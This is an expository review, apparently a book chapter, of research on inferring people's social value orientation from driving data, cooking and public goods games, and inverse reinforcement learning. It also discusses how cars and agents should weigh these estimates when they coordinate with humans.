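Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate a driver's angle from three seconds of movement and feed it into a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible path for the next five seconds. The model also receives the automated car's own planned path. On NGSIM, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best competing method. On HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, it was 0.24 metres compared with 0.31. (These figures use the closest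 of several predicted paths.)

Zhou and colleagues also tried giving every driver the same angle.

| Angle given to the model | Average error, NGSIM | Average error, HighD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Estimated continually | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Estimating the angle improved on the best single value for all drivers by 3 or 4 centimetres. We can't tell from this comparison whether the gain came from knowing the individual driver or from following her changes from moment to moment. Testing that would require a fixed angle for each driver, which Schwarting and colleagues included but Zhou and colleagues did not.

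The angle in *SocialTraj* is also a worse measure of concern for others. Its social reward includes keeping a safe distance, so a driver who hangs back out of fear will tend to get a higher angle. Zhou and colleagues assume that SVO stays constant during a short interaction, but in their merging example, the estimate for the driver already in the lane rises from about 0° to 135° and then falls to about 22°. The merging driver's estimate also climbs towards 135° as she speeds up in her new lane. Under their formula, someone at 135° wants less for herself, which seems wrong for a driver who has just made the merge she wanted. They explain the rise by saying that her speeding up benefits both cars, but wanting both to benefit would put her near 45°.

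Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, try to infer whether a driver will yield to a car changing lanes. They call SVO a stable personality trait, but compute it afresh at every moment as

angle = arctan(distance the other car has just moved forward / distance the driver has just moved forward)

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the driver's angle is 45°. If she slows to 15, it rises to 53°, whether she is making room or braking for a lorry. It also rises if the other car speeds up while her own speed stays the same. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) similarly recalculates an angle at each moment from the movements of a pedestrian and a vehicle.

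Wang and colleagues combine the angle with the cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration. Their data come from 36 conflicts on Highway 101, and the driver yielded in 16 and passed in 20. They count each tenth of a second as a separate sample, which gives 2,196 samples from only 36 encounters. They also used SVO scores to help label the drivers as yielding or passing, so their finding that yielding drivers had higher angles is partly circular. The angle is calculated from the two cars' speeds, so it overlaps with their relative speed. The model treats the two as independent evidence given the driver's intention, which is likely to make it overconfident.

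In simulation, an automated car that used these predictions crashed in 7.52% of 5,000 trials, compared with 14.84% for the best of five methods that made no such predictions. It completed 92% of its lane changes, compared with 85%. This is good evidence that predicting whether someone will yield helps a car change lanes in this simulator. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the same predictor without the SVO angle, so the result isn't evidence that SVO helps. The simulated drivers also followed standard traffic formulas and had no SVO to infer.

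### What a driver wants and what she gets

Wang and colleagues' formula measures how the two cars fared, which can differ greatly from how much the driver cared about each. Suppose she can choose between 10 points for herself and 2 for the other driver, or 5 points each. If she weights both drivers' points equally, she takes the first option, because it totals 12 points rather than 10. The angle of her preference is 45°, but the angle of the outcome is arctan(2/10), or about 11°.

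Psychologists avoid this problem in the ring measure by arranging the options on a circle, so that the best option for someone with an angle of 45° is itself at 45°. A driver's options aren't arranged this way.

A master's thesis from Delft shows how far apart the two angles can be. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, starts from the problem that driving data mix people with different preferences. An algorithm that fits a single reward function to all of them may settle on an arbitrary compromise or copy one group. Koev therefore lets the designer choose a target angle α. Training penalises the squared difference between the learned reward and

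k × [cos(α) × the car's own driving reward + sin(α) × its effect on others]

k sets the strength of the target. The effect on others is positive when the car slows to let them through, negative when it makes them brake, and zero when nobody is near. So the algorithm can learn to drive from everyone in the data, while the designer decides how considerate the car should be.

Koev tested the method at a simulated junction, using equal numbers of recordings from selfish, prosocial and altruistic simulated drivers. The outcome angle in the table comes from the trained car's average reward and the average reward from the neighbours' side of the formula.

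| Target angle | Outcome angle | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° | 30° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° | 131° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

With no target, the car collided in 18% of trials and arrived in 24%. With a target of 90°, it avoided disturbing anyone mainly by standing still. The penalties for wasted time made its average reward negative, which pushed the outcome angle above 90°, even though the target gave that reward zero weight. In a simpler grid world, a target of 0° produced an outcome angle of −42°. The car had been trained only to pursue its own progress, but its rushing made others brake, so the angle would make it look competitive.

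Koev estimated the preferences of simulated drivers only, because real driving datasets do not record the drivers' social intentions, which are needed to check the estimates.

### Checking the angle against the person

Estimates of people's angles from their driving could be checked against the same people's slider scores, but no published study appears to have done this. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Social values behind the wheel*. They gave the slider to 947 drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia, and asked how likely they would be to break the speed limit in 24 to 32 pictured situations, but did not observe anyone driving.

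In both the West Midlands and Athens, people who said they often ignored speed limits also expected to speed in the pictured situations, with a coefficient of about 0.60. Higher SVO weakened this link in the West Midlands (by 0.495) and strengthened it in Athens (by 0.152). Kalantari and colleagues tested dozens of such effects, so a few should appear by chance, but these two were more than five standard errors from zero. Considerate drivers may sometimes adapt to the traffic around them instead of keeping strictly to the limit, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not measure what drivers thought was normal locally.

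In both places, drivers who more often let pedestrians cross or helped others to overtake also said they were more likely to speed, after the model accounted for their other habits. If people drive as they say they do, a machine shouldn't assume that a driver who waves a pedestrian across also keeps to the speed limit. Speeding involves other motives, such as impatience and confidence, and usually endangers no one in particular, whereas a driver who lets a pedestrian cross can see the person she is helping.

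The existing road datasets could not show whether the angle is a trait, even if their drivers had completed the slider. HighD covers 420 metres of motorway, so a car travelling at 108 km/h is in view for only 14 seconds. A better study would test the same people in a driving simulator on several days, with each person both merging and making room for others. It would vary how much time drivers lost by yielding, how much time they saved the other driver, and how dangerous it was to refuse. If the angle estimated when someone made room on Monday predicted how she merged on Thursday, after accounting for her caution and hurry, it would be reasonable to call it a preference. If it predicted only the next few seconds of the same encounter, it would still help a car to merge, but it would be weak evidence of how much she cares about other people.

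## Learning social preferences from recorded human play

Computer games avoid some of the problems of motorway studies, because the experimenter decides what a player gives up with each act and can program the partner. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 US adults playing a cooking game, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, and trained machines on the recordings. The researchers want machines to learn the values of the community they work in, as a child does, instead of following one moral code written for everyone.

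### Giving away onions

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks work on opposite sides of a counter and keep separate scores. Each soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds. The left cook has onions nearby, while the right cook has to walk further for them. The left cook can leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, which saves the right cook a trip but takes time from the left cook's own soup.

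Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. They didn't know that the other cook was always a bot. In rounds 1 and 3, the bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, the bot gave onions to a random half of the participants and never gave any to the rest.

In round 1, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. In round 3, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while those who had received none hardly changed. Everyone had played on the worse side by then, so that experience alone was not enough to make people more generous. The participants who were helped may have been returning a favour, or may have learned from the bot that giving away onions was a normal way to play.

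The random assignment makes this result more convincing than the comparison between the groups. The measure depends partly on skill. If two cooks each give away one onion, a quick one who delivers four soups scores 0.25, while a slow one who delivers one soup scores 1.

### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained the machines on round 1 only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it on the bridge or in her own pot. Only 476 ended on the bridge. The reward function was a small neural network that took 18 numbers describing the situation, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook was holding an onion. The algorithm worked as follows:

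1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
3. Count how often the policy leads to each situation, and compare this with the participants' traces.
4. Raise the reward for situations that the participants reached more often than the policy did, lower it for those they reached less often, and return to step 2.

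The researchers did this separately for the Latino and White traces. For comparison, they also trained one machine only on traces that ended in sharing and another only on traces that didn't. They then summarised each reward function with a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step on the way to the bridge / average reward per step on the way to the pot

Rewards are first rescaled from 0 to 1. If the steps to the bridge are worth 0.4 on average and the steps to the pot 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. The machine trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, and both ratios fell between those of the machine that always shared and the machine that never shared.

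The ratio ranks the machines sensibly, but it isn't an altruism weight. Even the machine trained never to share had a ratio above zero, because carrying an onion earns some reward wherever the cook takes it. The ratio also averages over steps, so it can stay the same when a trip to the bridge takes twice as long, even though the cook loses twice as much time from making their own soup.

Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the cook's own pot. The Latino function put a higher value than the White one on an onion on the bridge and on the other cook holding an onion. The other cook holding an onion was worth 0.27 times as much as an onion in the cook's own pot in the Latino function, and 0.08 times as much in the White one.

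A participant might give away onions because she cares about the other cook, thinks the kitchen is unfair, wants the calls for help to stop, hopes for a favour later or enjoys trying out the bridge. The algorithm puts all of these motives into one reward function, so the numbers above can't simply be read as λ = 0.27 and λ = 0.08. Each trace also ends before the other cook can pick up the onion, so the value on the other cook's onion may partly reflect onions he was already carrying.

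### New kitchens and a new game

Oliveira and colleagues applied the reward functions, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. The Latino function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. But no people played in these kitchens, so the comparison shows only that the difference between the two functions carried over to new layouts. Recordings of people playing in the same layouts would have been more useful, because they would show how much less each person shared when sharing took more steps.

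In the harder test, one agent starts with 5 units of money and another starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the first agent can give the other 1 unit. Occasionally, both receive income: 5, 10 or 15 units for the first agent and only 2 for the other. On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare.

The researchers matched "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand. They carried over the value of 1 for the first and 0.27 (Latino) or 0.08 (White) for the second. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, so an agent that is broke for one step loses 2 points. If a gift would keep the other agent solvent for one more step, then with the Latino value it is worthwhile when the chance that it leaves the giver broke for a step is below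 about 14% (0.27/2). With the White value, the limit is 4%.

The agent with the Latino value donated more often, as expected from these numbers, and still did so when the researchers changed the length of the game and the expenses. This shows that a machine can use a learned value in a different task once a person has told it which parts of the two tasks correspond. It doesn't show that the Latino participants would donate more money than the White ones, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so people may not see two games as alike just because a researcher does.

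Everyone received $2 however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lost them points but no money. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if players were paid for each soup.

### Reading a group's average into a person

The experiment produced one reward function for each group and none for individuals. The standard deviation of sharing in round 1 was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, both more than twice the 0.10 gap between the group averages. The reported statistics imply that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. The gap was statistically significant only in round 1.

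Some of the gap between the groups may have little to do with culture. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48% of the Latino participants but 22% of the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice as large an effect as cultural group. If this means that men gave away about 0.2 more onions per soup than women, the different proportions of men would explain about half of the gap. The groups still differed after adjustment for gender, age and politics, but the researchers trained the machines on the unadjusted recordings. The machines may therefore have learned differences due to gender as well as culture.

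Suppose a machine nevertheless starts from the group average and then watches a person play. In an invented example, people's true sharing rates vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one round measures a person's rate with an error of the same size. After one round, the best estimate is halfway between the group average and the rate the machine observed. The machine would estimate 0.37 for a Latino player who gave away 0.5 onions per soup, and 0.32 for a White player who did the same. After four rounds at that rate, the estimates would be 0.45 and 0.43.

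The label soon makes little difference to accuracy, but two people who behaved identically still get different estimates. A machine could avoid this by starting everyone from the same overall average, and on these data it would lose very little accuracy. The risk is greatest when the machine sees each person only briefly, as in a shop or a clinic, because it then has little evidence besides the label. Oliveira and colleagues warn that machines trained in this way could also pick up a community's prejudices, and propose monitoring what the machines learn and filtering their actions.

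### Players who keep changing course

A single reward function for a whole round also assumes that a person wants the same thing throughout. Hausladen and colleagues dropped that assumption in their study of 2,938 people playing public goods games of 7 to 30 rounds. Earlier studies had sorted such players into types but left about 16% to 32% of them in categories such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues suspected that many of these players followed a pattern that those methods had missed.

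They first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time. Suppose Anna gives 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 over five rounds and Ben gives 10, 10, 10, 10, 0. Compared round by round, they differ completely in rounds 3 and 4, although both gave everything and then stopped. Dynamic time warping compares two series after stretching them so that similar stretches line up:

D(i, j) = (x_i − y_j)² + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

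D(i, j) is the smallest total distance from matching the first i rounds of one series with the first j rounds of the other. Matching all of Anna's tens with Ben's tens and all of her zeros with his gives a total distance of zero. Hausladen and colleagues applied this method to two series at once, each player's own contributions and the average contribution of the rest of the group.

In ten-round games with groups of four, the researchers settled on six clusters of players. Players in the first gave almost nothing throughout. Players in two others gave nearly everything, one cluster in generous groups and the other despite ungenerous ones. Those in the fourth cooperated until they abruptly stopped for good, and those in the fifth gave less as the end approached. Players in the sixth, whom the researchers called Switchers, moved back and forth between high and low contributions.

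### Inferring hidden intentions

To interpret the clusters, they used hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues developed to study mice (*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, 2023). It works like the hidden-mood model of Anna's day, except that each hidden intention has its own reward function, not just its own λ. The chance of changing to another intention depends only on the current one.

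In the public goods version, a situation is the average contribution of the others and an action is the player's own contribution, each sorted into five levels. An intention therefore has 25 rewards. The algorithm estimates the rewards and the hidden intentions together:

1. Choose the number of intentions, and guess their reward functions and the probabilities of switching between them. At the start, each intention has about a 95% chance of continuing into the next round.
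2. For every round of every player, calculate the probability that each intention was active, using the rounds before and after as well.
3. Update the switching probabilities. The new probability of moving from cooperation to defection is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of rounds from which a cooperating player could have made one.
4. For each intention, collect rounds in proportion to the probability that it was active, and work out the rewards that would explain the choices in them.
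5. Return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 uses the noisy-rational rule in reverse. If a player with a cooperative intention gives everything 80% of the time and nothing 20% of the time, and β = 1, then giving everything is worth log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 more to her than giving nothing. The algorithm then subtracts the discounted value of the situations that each action leads to, which leaves the immediate reward. Other reward functions would fit the policy equally well, as is true of any single policy.

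Zhu and colleagues tested the method on mice exploring a maze with 127 positions. For mice short of water, two intentions fitted best, one leading to the water and the other back to the entrance. The water-seeking intention dominated early in each visit and faded later. This fits an animal that has drunk enough, so there was a reason outside the model to believe that the mice's goals had changed.

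### Switching, noise or learning?

Hausladen and colleagues also chose two intentions, which they interpreted as cooperating and defecting. They classed a cluster as Switchers if its members' intentions in successive rounds were almost unrelated, the estimated chance of switching was above 35%, and the more probable intention changed at least about once every four rounds. Clusters in three of the four game lengths met these criteria and together contained 628 players, 21.4% of the total.

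They conclude that this behaviour is neither noise nor gradual learning. The evidence against gradual learning is fairly good, since someone who slowly learns that giving loses money should contribute less over time, not keep returning to high contributions. But this much switching is hard to distinguish from noise.

Suppose a player gives a lot 90% of the time when she intends to cooperate and 10% of the time when she intends to defect. She gives a lot, then a little, then a lot again. If she has a 5% chance of switching intentions each round, it is about 40 times as probable that she meant to cooperate throughout and slipped once as that she switched to defection and back. If the chance is 45%, the switch is 6 times as probable as the slip. The algorithm's interpretation of the same three choices therefore depends on the switching rate it has estimated from everyone in the cluster.

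At a switching rate of exactly 50%, her intention in one round has no bearing on her intention in the next, so she gives a lot at random half the time. No amount of data could distinguish her from a player with a single intention and very noisy choices. The estimated rates for the Switcher clusters were between 39% and 48%. At 45%, the correlation between intentions in successive rounds is only 0.1, which is too weak to detect in one person's record of seven rounds.

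The choice of two intentions doesn't establish that players switch between them either. Adding a second intention improved the model's predictions of choices not used to fit it, by more than any later addition did. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, was lowest with one intention and rose with each new one. The comparison also pooled all players, including steady cooperators and steady free riders, so two intentions could improve the predictions even if nobody ever switched. In an appendix, Hausladen and colleagues describe the Switchers in the ten-round games as alternating "unpredictably between extreme actions" and treat their behaviour as noisier than that of the steady players.

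The figure of 21.4% also depends heavily on one set of experiments. Of the 628 Switchers, 456 came from seven-round games with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people. Among the other 1,828 players, about 9% were Switchers. The share fell as games got longer, from 41% in seven-round games to 34%, 10% and then zero in the longest. The researchers take this as a sign that people experiment at first and then settle down. That is plausible, but the games also differed in group size, and some of the 20-round games allowed punishment. A better test would be to check whether players in the 30-round games switched as often in their first seven rounds as players in the seven-round games did.

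We also can't infer much about any one player from the label. The criteria apply to clusters, so a player in a Switcher cluster may not meet them herself. In the ten-round games, the average Switcher was no closer to the other Switchers than to the nearest other cluster.

### After a single defection

Hausladen and colleagues argue that partners should be patient, because a Switcher who defects often cooperates again soon. They did not test this advice, but their estimates suggest how much patience is sensible.

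Suppose someone who has been contributing suddenly gives nothing. She may be a Switcher, with a 45% chance of giving again in the next round, or she may have stopped for good, with a 5% chance of giving again by mistake. If the two explanations are equally likely, she has a 25% chance of giving in the next round. If she does, the probability that she is a Switcher rises to 90%. If she gives nothing in the next two rounds, that probability falls to 25%.

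A reasonable partner would therefore keep contributing, perhaps a smaller amount, for a round or two, and then stop if nothing changes. With the 40-cent return described earlier, the partner loses 60 cents on every euro it contributes while waiting. That loss may be worth accepting early in a long relationship, but not right before a known last round.

Patience probably does little to get a Switcher to give again, since Switchers' contributions were only weakly correlated with those of the rest of their group (0.14, compared with 0.41 for other players). The main benefit of patience would be to avoid a chain of retaliation, because many people give less when they see others giving less. Patience is also easier between two people than in these experiments, where players saw only the others' average contribution and, in a group of 100, could not have noticed that one person had stopped giving.

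### Learning what each person values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the individual. They separate what a value means, which they assume everyone agrees on, from how much each person cares about it. In their example, a short drive through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a longer motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability gives the city route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway, even though she cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient.

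Their method first learns the scores from experts' judgements of how much better one course of action is than another for a given value. It then keeps the scores fixed and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain one agent's behaviour. If the two values were a person's own benefit and someone else's, λ would be the weight on the other person's benefit divided by the weight on their own. The method does not allow negative weights, so it could not represent hostility.

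They tested it on simulated agents. In a firefighting task that set professional caution against saving lives at any cost, the algorithm recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. This was an easy test, because it received each agent's complete policy instead of a limited recording. In a route-choice task based on Shanghai's roads, one agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The routes it predicted were still just as good on all three values. Fast roads also used less fuel, so the agent's choices could not show whether it cared about efficiency or sustainability, just as offers that benefit both people reveal little about altruism.

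The three approaches hold different things fixed, which limits what each can reveal about one person.

| Recordings | Held fixed | What it can tell about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | One reward function for everyone in a cultural group | Only what is typical of her group |
| Public goods games | Two intentions for each cluster, and how often its members switch | When she was probably cooperating, but not why |
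| Simulated firefighters and drivers | The meaning of each value, and each agent's weights over time | How much she cares about each value, if her choices set the values against each other |

The last approach comes closest to measuring an individual's social preferences, but it has the least evidence from people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested it on recordings of people making a series of decisions. They used 7,000 to 10,000 simulated comparisons to learn what each value meant, far more than most experts would want to make. They also acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means. If Latino and White participants had different ideas of what was fair in an unequal kitchen, for example, the method's results could wrongly show a difference in how much they cared about fairness.

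Two related papers infer groups from people's preferences instead of taking them from a questionnaire. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) balances how well each person's assigned set of weights represents their choices against how clearly the sets differ from one another. A single set for everyone would fit many people badly, while a separate set for each person would fit best but might include many near-duplicates. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines shared meanings with a separate set of weights for each group. In the cooking game, this approach could put a generous White participant and a generous Latino one in the same group because they had played alike. Someone whose preferences lay between two groups would still be described by a group average that didn't match their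 own preferences.

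## Using the estimate when working with people

A machine's designers must decide how it should respond to its estimate of someone's altruism. It could match the person, by acting as considerately as she does. It could complement her, by going ahead when she tends to give way and yielding when she doesn't. Or it could keep a fixed altruism weight and use the estimate only to predict what she will do.

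### Who goes first at a crossing

Suppose an automated car and a driver reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. If only one waits, that one loses 2 seconds. If both wait, each loses 5 seconds before somebody moves. If both go, they collide, which counts as a loss of 100 each.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | Car −5, driver −5 | Car −2, driver 0 |
| Car goes | Car 0, driver −2 | Car −100, driver −100 |

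Matching the other driver's behaviour works badly here, because two drivers who both yield will stall and two who both refuse to yield will crash. Doing the opposite works with either kind of driver, because one goes while the other yields.

A car that puts a fixed weight on the driver's payoff also complements her, provided it can predict what she will do. Let p be the probability that she yields. For a selfish car, going is worth −100 × (1 − p) and yielding is worth −5p − 2 × (1 − p), so going is better when p is above 95%. For a car with λ = 1, the threshold is 96%. The car's own altruism hardly matters compared with how well it predicts her. Her λ is only part of that prediction, since a selfish driver may yield out of fear and a considerate one may fail to yield because she hasn't seen the car.

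The weight λ that the car puts on her delay matters more if the car can slow down early enough for her to notice and go first. Suppose that waiting would now delay her by 5 seconds but the car's passenger by only 2. Going first is worth −5λ to the car and waiting is worth −2, so it lets her through if λ is above 0.4. A car that simply complements her behaviour would go first, because she is the kind of driver who yields. This avoids collisions, but considerate people like her do all the waiting. Over ten such crossings she would lose 50 seconds, whereas letting her go first would delay the passenger by 20 seconds in total.

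Matching makes more sense in a public goods game, where people do well when everyone gives rather than when they take opposite roles. A machine that keeps giving to someone who never gives only loses money. If it instead matches what people give, selfish people have a reason to cooperate.

### Learning from 3,456 crossings

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues had 96 people play a crossing game in groups of three. One player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Both were heading for the same point, and the players could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 were gone. The first to cross gained 50 points. A collision left the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The third player played with a simple robot,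 and nobody knew who their partner was. The experiment produced 3,456 crossings between people, each lasting about six seconds.

The researchers compared high-scoring crossings with low-scoring ones and drew three principles. It should become clear early who will go first. The two players' SVO angles should add up to about 90°, with one pressing ahead and the other yielding. The players should also respect their relative advantages, so that whoever starts closer or faster usually goes first, and the pedestrian, who has more to lose in a collision, is more cautious.

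The SVO angle here is the moment-by-moment kind used in the driving studies, not an estimate of a lasting trait. It depends on the players' speeds, with the pedestrian's doubled to make them comparable:

tan(angle) = exp(other's average speed so far) / exp(own average speed so far + own current speed − usual speed)

The sum of the two players' angles can show that both are racing or that both are hanging back, but not which of them will yield. Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to 90° if and only if their tangents multiply to 1. Multiplying the two players' formulas cancels the average speeds, so the angles add up to 90° whenever the two current speeds average to the usual speed. For example, if the usual speed is 3 metres per second, both players have averaged the same speed so far, and one is now moving at 4 and the other at 2, their angles are about 20° and 70°. If both are instead moving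 at 3, their angles are both 45° and the sum is still 90°, although they may be about to collide.

Yang and colleagues then let five language models take over from a player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recordings. A neural network trained on the human games estimated the risk of collision and the chance of going first. When the prompt contained only the rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher collision risk than people, without going first more often. Telling the models to fear collisions made them safer but too timid, and asking them to predict the other player's next move changed little. Those three models had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often when the prompt included the three principles. The researchers chose small, fast models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do without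 such help.

The models were still too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Then 24 new participants played with these networks. With the three principles, the agent and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as with the basic prompt, and 43% more than the pairs of people in the original experiment. The human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any other agent.

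The fourfold improvement is probably due in large part to the heavy penalty for collisions, which leave a pair with a combined −250 points. For example, a hypothetical pair that scores 130 in every game without a collision would average only 35 if it collided in a quarter of its games. A more demanding comparison is with the agent that had been told to avoid collisions, which the new agent beat by 12%. The 43% advantage over human pairs is more impressive, though it comes from comparing different groups of participants.

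In simulated games, networks trained to imitate the human players scored lower than the agent with the three principles. A network trained only on the best human crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

### What the SVO principle adds

Yang and colleagues also tested the principles separately, using DeepSeek and the two-second method. Adding only the SVO principle reduced the estimated collision risk without changing the chance of going first, as did adding only one of the others. The risk was lowest with all three principles.

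This is some evidence for the SVO principle, but besides angles, the prompt included advice to speed up if both players were too accommodating and to slow down if both were too aggressive. That advice might have worked just as well without any mention of SVO. The recorded players could not react to what the model did, and no one played live against an agent that had only this principle.

Agents without the principle about relative advantage scored lower when each agent played against a copy of itself. Two identical agents may both work out that one of them should yield but have no way to decide which. They can use a difference in starting position or speed to decide.

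The robots in the original experiment show how a machine might use a fixed orientation. Each robot adjusted its speed towards a target angle of 30°, 45° or 60° until both players were near the crossing point. On average, participants scored about as well against these robots as against people. That average combines all three types of robot, so it does not show which target would suit people best.

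### Predicting a partner from a profile

A machine that knew someone's slider answers could give them to a language model and ask what she would do next. Saponara and colleagues tried something close to this with eight models and a game in which two players alternate, each choosing to take the pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass. Whoever takes it gets three quarters, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes it in six turns, the players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

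Altruism should make people take later in the game than they otherwise would. On the first turn, taking gives a player 30 points and her partner 10. If she passes and he takes on the next turn, she gets 20 and he gets 60. Passing is better for her if her λ is above 0.2. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.43 on the second turn and 0.69 on the fifth, so even someone who expects her partner to take on the next turn may pass early in the game and take on a later turn.

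The models behaved roughly in this way. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models people's slider answers from an earlier experiment, more prosocial answers made the models less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the version that could end with nothing, where stopping was better for both players. Combining the models' choices across all the profiles brought them closer to the human group's choices, reducing the error by an average of 25% in the version that could end with nothing and 36% in the other.

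The remaining errors were often large. In the version that could end with nothing, only two of the eight models came closer to human behaviour than a player who chose at random, with even odds, whether to take. The best model in the other version, GPT-5.4-Mini, had mostly failed a test of whether it understood the game. The comparison was also with the group as a whole, so it doesn't show that a model can predict an individual's moves from that person's answers.

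### Cooperating without seeing others' rewards

A machine that cares about people can do little for them unless it knows what they want. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) proposes an alternative to inferring this. Each simulated agent learns to predict its own reward and applies the same prediction to what it sees others do, as if it were in their place.

In one game, five agents are in a locked room. If at least three pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, the door opens and each agent standing at it gains 10. The best total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and the other two exit (2 × 10 − 3). Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever, so they score zero. An agent using the new method has learned from its own exits that leaving is worth 10 points, so it recognises that opening the door benefits others. Some versions of the method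 reached 17 points without seeing other agents' rewards.

The method assumes that others value the same things as the agent. In an experiment where two of five agents valued apples twice as highly as the others did, the group still cooperated, but those two got about as many apples as everyone else. With people, the mistake could be worse. A kitchen robot rewarded for delivering soup would infer that Anna was having a good day whenever she delivered a lot of soup, even if she would rather have been cooking.

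Mohamed and colleagues also looked at who did the work. In another game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Agents that could see one another's true rewards and valued the others' gains earned the highest total, but the two poorest agents in these groups did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and judged others by their own rewards shared the cleaning and the apples almost equally, for a total only about 12% lower. This version stopped working when agents could see only part of the map, because they misjudged who was ahead.

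### How considerate people want a machine to be

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested how people respond to machines with a fixed social value orientation (SVO) in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. In three studies, 501 people collected coins alongside artificial partners trained with an SVO angle of either 0° or 45°. In the basic version, players earned 1 point for any coin they picked up, but if it was their partner's colour, the partner lost 2 points. Participants found the 45° partners warmer and preferred them.

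In the last study, 301 people played once with a partner and then chose whether to play again with it or alone. Their ratings of its warmth predicted this choice better than their scores did, and their ratings of its competence did not clearly help predict it. People rated the partner after the game, so some may have called it warm because they had enjoyed playing with it.

People can like an altruistic machine and still take advantage of it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner and after exchanging messages. The language-model partners were selfish, fully cooperative or "fair", meaning they balanced their own interest with the common one but slightly favoured their own. Participants who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with the fair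 ones about as much as people cooperated with each other. They cooperated less with the fully cooperative machines, even though they rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners.

Wang and colleagues found that cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The analysis pooled cooperative, fair and selfish agents, and the fair ones broke promises more often than the cooperative ones and less often than the selfish ones, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the types rather than an effect of breaking promises. The experiment suggests that a machine should not cooperate unconditionally where people can gain by exploiting it. There is less reason for this caution at a crossing, because someone has to go first.

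### People may be less generous to machines

Most estimates of altruism come from people dealing with other people, or with partners they believe to be people, so the estimates may be too high when the partner is a machine. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that 604 Americans cooperated less with an artificial partner than with a human one. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated equally with both (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

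Each participant played either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game once, for real money. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose. The second player can then take 70 points each, or 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. Choosing 70 each means giving up 30 points so that her partner gets 70, which is worthwhile to her if her λ is above 0.43. Someone who would share with a person but not with a machine therefore has a λ above 0.43 for the person and below 0.43 for the machine.

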